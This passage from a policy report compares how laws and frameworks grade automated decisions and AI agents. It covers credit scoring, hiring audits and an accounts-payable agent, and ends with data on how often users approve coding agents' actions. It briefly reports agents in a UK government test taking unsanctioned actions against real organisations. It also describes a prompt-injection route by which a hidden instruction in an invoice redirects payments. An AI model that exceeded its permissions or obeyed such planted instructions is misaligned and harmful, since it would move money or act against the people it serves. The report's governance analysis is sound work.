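Colorado probably has the lowest threshold, since a tool materially influences a decision there if it plays a meaningful role in it, according to National Law Review. But the state has also made the duties lighter than in its 2024 AI Act, which would have required impact assessments and risk management for "high-risk" systems. In December 2025 a presidential order singled out that law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that this pressure led to the narrower law that the governor signed on 14 May 2026. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company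 x.AI could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

It also matters which decision a law is applied to. Suppose a program scores 500 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the files of the 50 with the highest scores and invites ten to an interview. The company can truthfully say that a recruiter chooses whom to interview, but the other 450 applicants are rejected on their scores alone, and nobody reads their files. They are in the same position as the patients whom IMDRF's prediabetes program never flags.

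### What British law expects of a reviewer

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new law in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), to be meaningfully involved, a person should review the decision while they can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind it. For example, a manager who examines attendance data before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, even though software flagged the employee.

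The reviewer has to do this for every person, because spot checks leave the other decisions with no human involvement. By that standard, the 450 rejected applicants received solely automated decisions. Patients in the second phase of Utah's AI prescription pilot would also receive them, because doctors in that phase read every renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy.

The Act also requires anyone judging a reviewer's involvement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The ICO says profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge.

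These criteria describe conditions for a good review, but none concerns how many errors the reviewer catches. An employer could meet them with reviewers as well prepared as the physicians in the Pakistani trial and still let many of the program's mistakes through.

Intelligence services face a weaker test under the same Act. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would avoid that label if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it.

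The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a code of practice, which courts will probably have to take into account. Ministers can also declare by regulation that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

Estimates of how common such decisions are depend heavily on who applies the definition. In 2024, only 1 percent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, reported making solely automated decisions, according to ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The update also says that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that real use is low because people remain involved. But ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator's study of hiring,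 found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. The 1 percent may therefore partly reflect what businesses call their systems.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

All these tests depend on human involvement within the organisation that makes the final decision. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier step, the supply of a credit score by SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and other businesses.

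A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action, so OQ sued it, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22.

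The Court checked the three conditions of the article in turn:

1. **There has to be a decision.** The Court gave the word a broad meaning that includes calculating a score.
2. **The decision has to rest solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically by profiling the applicant.
3. **It has to affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way.** The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

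The Court concluded that the score itself is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

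An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the same Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms they could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

The SCHUFA ruling is based on a score's actual influence, whereas most of the rules for medical software are based on the role the maker describes. SCHUFA's formal role was to inform lenders, and a bank employee could in theory have ignored the score. Neither fact helped SCHUFA, because in practice a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

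But a rule based on influence is hard to apply in advance. SCHUFA might sell the same score to a bank that follows it almost every time and to a landlord who treats it as one factor among several. The score would count as a decision only when the bank uses it, and SCHUFA may not know how each customer uses it. A regulator that has to choose a product's tier before sale would face the same problem.

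The Court also gave no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't show how much staff rely on the scores. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same result from their own information about income and debts. The bank could test this by hiding the score from staff in a random sample of applications. If staff still refused 90 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, the score would be changing few outcomes, but if they refused only 40, it would be changing more than half.

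### The EU AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The AI Act first classifies a system by its purpose. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Article 6(3) then lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, exempt it if its task is too minor to materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates with examples.

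| Condition | Could be exempt | Could not be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as more or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Replacing someone's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking officials' completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
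| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the case |

Under the draft, whether a task counts as preparatory depends on its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". This is close to a test of directness, but it measures distance to the decision rather than the number of independent checks. The draft is also stricter than the FDA's current policy. The FDA tolerates some software that recommends a single treatment if a doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. The Commission considers a specific recommendation decisive even when an official makes the final choice, so software that makes one cannot count as preparatory.

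The AI Act also differs from the privacy laws in how it treats human review. A person's real involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't affect whether a use is on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission warns that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement. Instead, the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, along with other things such as accuracy.

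A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their reliability or performance is. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could have qualified for the exemption if it didn't also evaluate the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The profiling rule matters most for software that evaluates people, including many hiring and credit tools. A program that calculates individuals' credit scores would be high-risk even if banks hardly relied on the scores, so nobody would have to establish whether banks "draw strongly" on them. The drawback is that a program with little influence on lending would have to meet the same duties as one that determines nearly every refusal.

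The draft also addresses a weakness in IMDRF's framework, which lets a program keep its own category when it becomes part of a larger system. The Commission would assess connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider could not avoid the duties by splitting a hiring tool into separate modules for extracting facts from CVs, comparing them and producing a shortlist. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

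Descriptions of intended purpose still count, but the European Commission wants them to be consistent. In the draft's section on general principles, it says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. A model that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything can also count as intended for high-risk uses.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The exemption doesn't cover AI in products such as medical devices, where a separate rule determines whether the AI is high-risk.

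None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

### What employers did with New York's threshold

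New York City's hiring law offers the best evidence of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether they meet a legal threshold. Employers must commission a yearly audit comparing how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

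A criterion's formal weight can differ greatly from its influence. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a weighted average of three ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The software's score counts for 30 percent, and two managers' ratings count for 35 percent each. The software's scores span the full scale, but the managers know little about the applicants and rate everyone between 70 and 80. The software can then move an applicant's total by up to 30 points, and the managers together by at most 7. The software largely determines the ranking, yet the employer can argue that no audit is necessary because the software isn't the heaviest criterion.

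Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or 5 percent, and notices from 13. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that these figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be ignoring the law. Two employers can use the same tool and have different duties because they describe its role differently.

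For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is large enough to suggest that many employers either consider themselves exempt or don't comply, but it doesn't measure evasion, because not all of that software falls under the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

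The published results may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found that 96 percent of the ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This could be because the tools are good or because employers chose not to publish bad results. Gerchick and colleagues also found that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 when they accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

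Employers have a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals discrimination could help lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants can rarely tell whether a tool influenced their rejection, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

The city did little to correct employers' judgements. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the auditors tested the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

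Europe's database should avoid part of this problem, because providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3) have to leave a record that authorities can check. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the high-risk list doesn't have to register it. Authorities would have to find such systems themselves, as New York would have to find employers that consider their tools not important enough to need an audit.

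### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules on human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. Of the 41 policies he surveys, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require meaningful human involvement. Green thinks the word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. Restricting only these decisions also leaves out many of the most controversial government tools, because an official already makes the final decision.

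Stricter wording doesn't solve the problem if people are poor at recognising a program's errors. Green cites London police who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk assessment tools, but frequently by detaining defendants the tools recommended releasing.

Green worries more that having a human reviewer makes a flawed tool acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them, although nobody had shown that judges could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. Wisconsin's court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but still allowed it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who made the decision.

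There are still good reasons to keep human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software estimates the risk that a child will suffer neglect or abuse, a study Green cites found that staff overrode many of its errors. People who contest a decision can also supply information the program lacked. If a credit agency has confused a loan applicant with a debtor of the same name, an employee who sees the applicant's papers can correct the mistake at once. Such an employee is a more independent check than a reviewer who sees only the program's output.

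Green replies that such rights put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask for a review. The insurance cases support this, since very few of the UnitedHealth patients appealed. A right to contest decisions therefore helps correct individual mistakes but does little about errors that nobody reports.

Green doesn't want governments to rely on the software alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why it needs an algorithm and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. This would suit a welfare office better than a private employer, which has no comparable democratic process and may change its hiring software every year.

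Green's objection is strongest against laws like those of Britain and California, where a reviewer's involvement removes the duties attached to automated decisions. It is weaker against the AI Act and the US federal memorandum, which require oversight alongside other safeguards. Lawmakers who want to keep rules like Britain's and California's could treat an employer's decisions as human only if its reviewers catch a set share of errors planted to test them.

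## Grading AI agents by how directly they act

A credit score enters a lending decision at one point, so a court can at least ask how strongly the bank relied on it. An AI agent can inform, recommend and act within a single task. Suppose a company buys an accounts-payable agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent can work in four ways:

- **Summarise.** It lists the supplier, amount, due date and bank account, and a clerk decides whether to pay.
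- **Recommend.** It proposes a payment, which the clerk approves or rejects.
- **Pay after a delay.** It sends the money after 24 hours unless the clerk stops it.
- **Pay at once.** It sends the money immediately.

The software can be identical in all four cases. How directly it acts depends on whether the customer connects it to a bank account and what the customer allows it to do there. The vendor may not know what each customer has chosen. One company may use all four settings on the same day, for example by letting the agent pay electricity bills immediately but only summarise disputed invoices.

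In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents' hacking skills on simulated networks with live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but internet access had turned test outputs into real actions, such as submitting malicious code to a public software project.

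### User roles, liability and separate dimensions

Researchers have proposed several scales for grading agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Its five levels describe the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
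| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

Developers can choose a low level of autonomy even for a very capable agent, because they can make it stop and ask. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it has little agency if its only tool is a calculator.

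These levels describe how the user and the agent share a whole task, not how many checks precede a particular payment. At level 1, the clerk might sort the invoices, ask the agent to prepare each transfer and then approve it. At level 4, the agent does everything except the final approval. In both cases one person approves the payment, but the level 1 clerk has seen more of the invoices and is probably more likely to notice a mistake. Payment after a 24-hour delay doesn't fit the scale well. It needs no approval, so it isn't quite level 4, but the clerk can stop a single payment without switching off the agent, which a level 5 user cannot do.

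Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, also has five levels, but uses them to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside systems.

The brief models its approach to liability on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for the way it drives itself. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from the party best placed to prevent the harm. By analogy, users would carry most of the liability for agents at levels 1 to 3, and more would shift to developers at levels 4 and 5. But in the brief's summary, the shift begins at levels 3 and 4. This inconsistency affects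 the accounts-payable agent because Interface gives user approval of financial transactions as an example of a control that level 3 or 4 agents might have.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, each from 0 to 5, because they think a single scale hides too much. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment. They give level 3 autonomy to both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. But they rate Claude's efficacy 3 and AlphaGo's only 1, because AlphaGo can only affect a game.

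Efficacy comes closest to directness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. Their efficacy grades combine how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical (it handles tangible objects). A bank transfer, the accounts-payable agent's most important action, doesn't fit any of these, because the agent makes the payment without going through a person and no object moves.

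| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns the level | The agent when it pays at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement in the task | The developer, with certification by an outside body | Level 5 if the clerk can only watch |
| Interface | Breadth of functions, control and access | Courts and insurers, when they allocate liability | Probably level 4 or 5, with more liability for the developer |
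| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | The two authors, for four example systems | High autonomy, uncertain efficacy |

The certification test that Feng and colleagues propose is flawed because it measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it is free to do. Testers would first run the agent without a user, then gradually add human help until it completed enough of its tasks. An agent that succeeded alone would be at level 5. An agent that never asks before paying and often pays the wrong supplier would fail the run without a user, so it could be placed at a lower level than a reliable agent with the same permissions.

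The names of the levels can also confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of several scales, includes one on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent leads the work. A contract that allows a "consultant-level" agent could mean either. Companies may still come to share one vocabulary. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, has adopted Feng and colleagues' levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones.

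### Adding the amount and the chance of getting it back

To decide which payments need a second check, the company has to consider the amount and whether it could recover the money, not just the agent's level of autonomy.

Suppose the clerk catches 80 percent of errors when working from a summary, 60 percent when approving a recommendation and 20 percent during the 24-hour delay. If the agent pays at once, nobody catches any. The company usually recovers 95 percent of the money it sends to a regular supplier by mistake, but only 10 percent if the money goes to an account it has never paid before. With these invented figures, the average loss per error is:

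| Payment | Summarise | Recommend | Pay after 24 hours | Pay at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to a regular supplier | $4 | $8 | $16 | $20 |
| $40,000 to a regular supplier | $400 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $40,000 to a new account | $7,200 | $14,400 | $28,800 | $36,000 |

The loss is five times larger when an agent pays immediately than when it summarises, but 1,800 times larger for the riskiest payment than for the smallest. Tiers based on directness alone would put the heaviest duties on an action that loses $20 per error and the lightest on one that loses $7,200. Adding ranks together, as IMDRF does for medical software, would not fix this, because paying $400 immediately would score 5 (4 for directness and 1 for consequences), while summarising the invoice from the new account would score 4.

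Directness still matters because the company can change it, whereas the company can't choose what its suppliers charge. For new accounts, the company could require the clerk to phone the supplier on a number it already has on file. If the call caught 95 percent of the errors the clerk missed when approving a recommendation, the average loss would fall from $14,400 to $720.

A payment is fully reversible during the 24-hour delay, but this helps only if somebody checks it in that time. A payment the agent schedules on Friday evening goes out on Saturday evening, before the clerk is back at work. The company could avoid this by counting only working hours toward the delay.

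### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers both directness and consequences. It published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

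IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An accounts-payable agent that follows a fixed procedure but can send money has little autonomy but a consequential action-space. IMDA also asks companies to consider how easily they could reverse an action. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. IMDA suggests, for example, requiring human approval only for payments above a set amount.

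The framework describes how Dayos, a business-software company, graded types of action instead of whole agents. When it replaced its IT help desk software with an agent, it first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve them without an engineer, subject to regular audits of a sample |
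| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The scheme is practical, but password resets may not belong in the lightest tier. If an impostor obtains a reset, staff can change the password again but can't retrieve any data the impostor has already copied. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but this offers no protection because the impostor would be the one confirming.

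A similar problem arises in accounts payable. Changing a supplier's bank details in the company's records redirects every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices. A scheme based on amount and reversibility would grade the change as harmless, because the change itself moves no money and takes seconds to reverse.

### When a summary triggers a payment

Suppose the company limits its first agent to summaries and buys a second agent to make payments. The second agent reads each summary, checks that the amount is below $5,000 and pays at once. Out of 1,000 summaries, ten contain a wrong amount below that limit. When the clerk worked from the summaries and caught 80 percent of errors, two wrong payments went out, but the second agent makes all ten. Wrong payments have increased fivefold, although the first agent is as accurate as before.

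Grading each agent separately misses this, because neither assessment records that the clerk has gone. The summariser only informs and has no access to the bank, so it gets the lowest tier. Under IMDRF's 2014 rule for modules, it would keep that tier after the company connected it to the paying agent. The paying agent gets a higher tier because it moves money, but testers who give it correct summaries will find that it pays every invoice correctly.

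The two agents also create an opening for fraud. A criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the summariser list a different bank account, a technique called prompt injection. Each agent looks reasonably safe alone, because the summariser can't pay anyone and the paying agent never opens a stranger's document, but together they give an outsider a route to the company's money. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a whole system and would reveal the route from the invoice to the bank. IMDA also warns that when several agents work together, they may behave in ways that can't be predicted by testing each one separately.

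Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the original request, whether a person or another AI, so a system could count as level 4 with no human approver. A third agent could approve payments instead, but like the overseer that ARPA-H plans for medical agents, it would add little if it made the same mistakes as the other agents. It should therefore check the bank account against the company's own supplier records.

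It therefore makes more sense to grade the whole path from invoice to payment by the independent checks along it. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would similarly assess connected components as one system. This requires someone to know the whole path. In medicine, *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that developers may be able to validate an agent's tools one by one, but responsibility for the combined workflow remains unresolved. The path is even harder to trace if a supplier's own agent writes the invoices, because the company can't inspect that agent.

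### Grading the product, the deployment or each action

A regulator could grade the agent as a product, each customer's deployment of it, or the individual actions it takes. Grading the product is simplest, because one assessment before sale covers every customer. But if 400 customers use the accounts-payable agent only for summaries and 100 connect it to a bank, a single tier will be too strict for the 400 or too lenient for the 100.

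Product tiers stop distinguishing between products when the products are open-ended agents. IMDA points out that agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and browser can do anything a person can do that way. If the most dangerous possible use determined the tier, nearly all such agents would be in the top tier. Assessing the product can still establish whether it has features that every customer needs, such as reliable logs and spending limits that the model can't override.

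Grading the deployment accounts for the permissions a customer actually grants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing each deployment regularly, because new tools or memory can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same. Bergman, a health researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that the review process in a US executive order on AI applies to models, whereas "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

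Some companies already grade their own deployments. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels, according to IMDA. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels need further technical review and automatic enforcement of company rules. But regulators can't inspect every deployment, and a company that grades its own has a reason to choose a low level, as New York's experience with hiring software suggests. A single level is also too coarse for the company that uses all four payment settings, because a level strict enough for a $40,000 transfer to a new account would also require the clerk to approve every electricity bill.

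Grading each action avoids that problem. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, by default reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and the approval expires at the end of the session. But grading actions is difficult when open-ended agents can invent new ones. Tencent gives the example of a command that begins like a permitted request for documentation but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require new approval, but only if it detects that the command is suspicious. Grading is also difficult for an agent that uses a browser, because the same mouse click could close a window, pay a bill or accept a contract.

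The company can deal with this by grading the few places where actions take effect, such as the bank's payment system, the mail server and the supplier database. The agent can't pay anyone without going through the bank, however unusual its plan. IMDA recommends access controls rather than written instructions to the model, and suggests refusing by default any new type of action that the company has no approval policy for.

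An agent's actions need a limit on their total as well as on each one. An agent that may pay up to $1,000 without approval can send $9,000 in ten payments of $900. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, limits the total for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. This caps the loss even if the agent behaves unexpectedly, but money within the ceiling could still go to the wrong people.

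Grading by action is the best of the three options when a company can force every consequential action through such controlled points. If it can't, the whole deployment should get the grade of the most dangerous action the agent can take. An agent with an unrestricted browser that is logged in to the company's bank would be graded as an agent that makes payments immediately, even if the company bought it to write summaries.

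### Dividing the duties

No single party knows enough to carry all the duties. IMDA's description of the supply chain includes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the companies that build the agent, the deployer and the end users. Most of the relevant controls in the accounts-payable example belong to three of them:

| Party | What it controls | Duties that would fit | What it may not know |
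|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Accuracy, logs and built-in limits | Publish error rates for each task and announce model changes | Which accounts and other agents a customer connects |
| Deployer (the company) | Permissions, payment limits and the clerk's workload | Grade the actions, trace the whole path and test the clerk's reviews | Why the model made a mistake |
| Tool provider (the bank) | Whether a transfer goes through | Enforce limits and hold first payments to new accounts | Whether the invoice is genuine |

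A developer can test a narrow accounts-payable agent on thousands of invoices before selling it. The developer of an open-ended agent can't foresee every task, so more of the work falls to the deployer and the tool provider. The bank's duties would change least, because a transfer looks the same to the bank whatever kind of agent requested it.

Small deployers may lack the expertise to carry out their share of the duties. IMDA advises companies to demand information from vendors about what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to restrict the agent's use or choose another product if the vendor doesn't provide enough. A small company has little power to negotiate for this information, which is a good reason to make some of the developer's duties mandatory.

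Interface's liability shift could weaken the deployer's incentives. Suppose the company switches the agent from recommending payments to making them immediately. The clerk now has less control. If less control simply meant less liability, the company would be liable for less after making the system riskier. Interface recognises this moral hazard and wants neither side to be "fully off the hook". It would keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it.

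The comparison with cars is weak here because a company can give an agent new abilities, for example by connecting it to the company's bank account, whereas a passenger can't do this with a car. Britain also requires a regulator to authorise self-driving cars before they go on the road, and Interface notes that agents have no equivalent. A fairer rule would make the company liable for harm that results from the permissions it granted, and the developer liable when the agent exceeds those permissions or performs worse than advertised.

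*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* assigns clinical accountability to the licensed professionals who approve diagnoses and treatments, and responsibility for a record to whoever signs it. This works only if somebody approves each action. In accounts payable, the same rule would make the clerk responsible for recommended payments that the clerk approves, but nobody in particular responsible for automatic ones, even though the manager who switched off the approvals made the more important decision.

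### When permissions change

An agent's grade has to change when its permissions change. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a certificate covers one set of technical specifications, including the model, instructions and tools, in one operating environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate lapses and the developer has to apply again, though the process could be quicker for minor changes.

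This is manageable for a product with a fixed set of tools. If 2,000 customers each add three tools a year to an open-ended agent, the certifying body would have 6,000 changes to consider for that agent alone. IMDA's approach is easier to apply at that scale. It advises companies to define in advance which changes trigger a review and to sort changes accordingly. For the accounts-payable agent, a reasonable list of triggers would be:

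- access to a new system in which the agent can send, change or delete something
- a higher limit for single or total payments
- the removal of a human or automatic check
- a connection that passes the agent's output to another agent
- a new model or a major change to its instructions
- access to a new source of text written by outsiders

If an agent can already make payments, giving it access to the company's email lets anyone who knows the address send it instructions. Companies could easily overlook this risk from outside text, because permission to read seems harmless. Access to an internal holiday calendar carries much less risk, and companies could grant it without a review.

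Connecting two agents is another change that is easy to miss, because the customer may do it without telling either vendor. The paying agent could refuse input from any source the company hasn't registered. The company would then have to record a new connection before it would work, and auditors could start from that record.

### Letting agents earn permissions

An agent's permissions can also expand gradually as it proves reliable. *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a long-term solution for medicine.

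TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), the university's summary of the paper, sets out the proposals in three stages. For now, regulators could extend enforcement discretion to some agents or stop classifying them as medical devices. In the medium term, makers could choose alternative routes to market. Regulators would then monitor how these products perform in real use and could return a product to the ordinary rules after misconduct. In the long term, agents would have to earn their autonomy, much as in the "digital residency" that Utah is considering.

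The long-term proposal ties an agent's autonomy to evidence, while enforcement discretion would relax the rules before the agent has a record. Enforcement discretion is therefore only suitable for agents that cannot yet do much without a clinician. The researchers also doubt that regulatory sandboxes like Utah's could support widespread use, because sandboxes take so much of the authorities' time. Monitoring every agent's performance in real use would take a lot of time too, unless makers collected most of the data.

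*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* says the approval routes for agents are unclear and suggests adding autonomy to a framework that currently grades software by scope and scale. Autonomy, scope and scale all matter for earned permissions, because a good record in one kind of task is weak evidence about another. A thousand correct payments to regular suppliers might justify letting the accounts-payable agent pay those suppliers immediately, but they give little indication of how well it would recognise a fraudulent new account.

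The record also has to show what the agent did before anyone corrected it. Suppose it recommends 1,000 payments, ten of them wrong, and the clerk stops nine of the wrong ones. The bank statement will include only one wrong payment, about 0.1 percent of the total, but the company should expect about 1 percent to be wrong if it lets the agent pay without the clerk.

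## Whether people check what agents ask them to approve

The accounts-payable agent is not in the most direct tier because a clerk approves its recommendations. Many agents on sale similarly pause before a risky step, describe what they are about to do and wait for the user's permission. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully users check the step before approving it, which developers and researchers have started to measure.

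### Approval rates in coding agents

Most of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each of these steps by default. Users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Neither article gives the number of requests counted.

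Users were more critical when Claude Code presented a plan, an outline of its proposed work, and rejected 39 percent of plans. Some users had probably changed their minds or preferred another approach, so this figure does not measure how often they found a mistake in a plan.

By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off some or all of the requests, either by bypassing the permission system or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the system bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that the use of full automatic approval rises with experience, from about 20 percent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent among people with 750.

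*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed similar habits among internal users of Codex, its coding agent. A sizable minority had a rule allowing every command that begins with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

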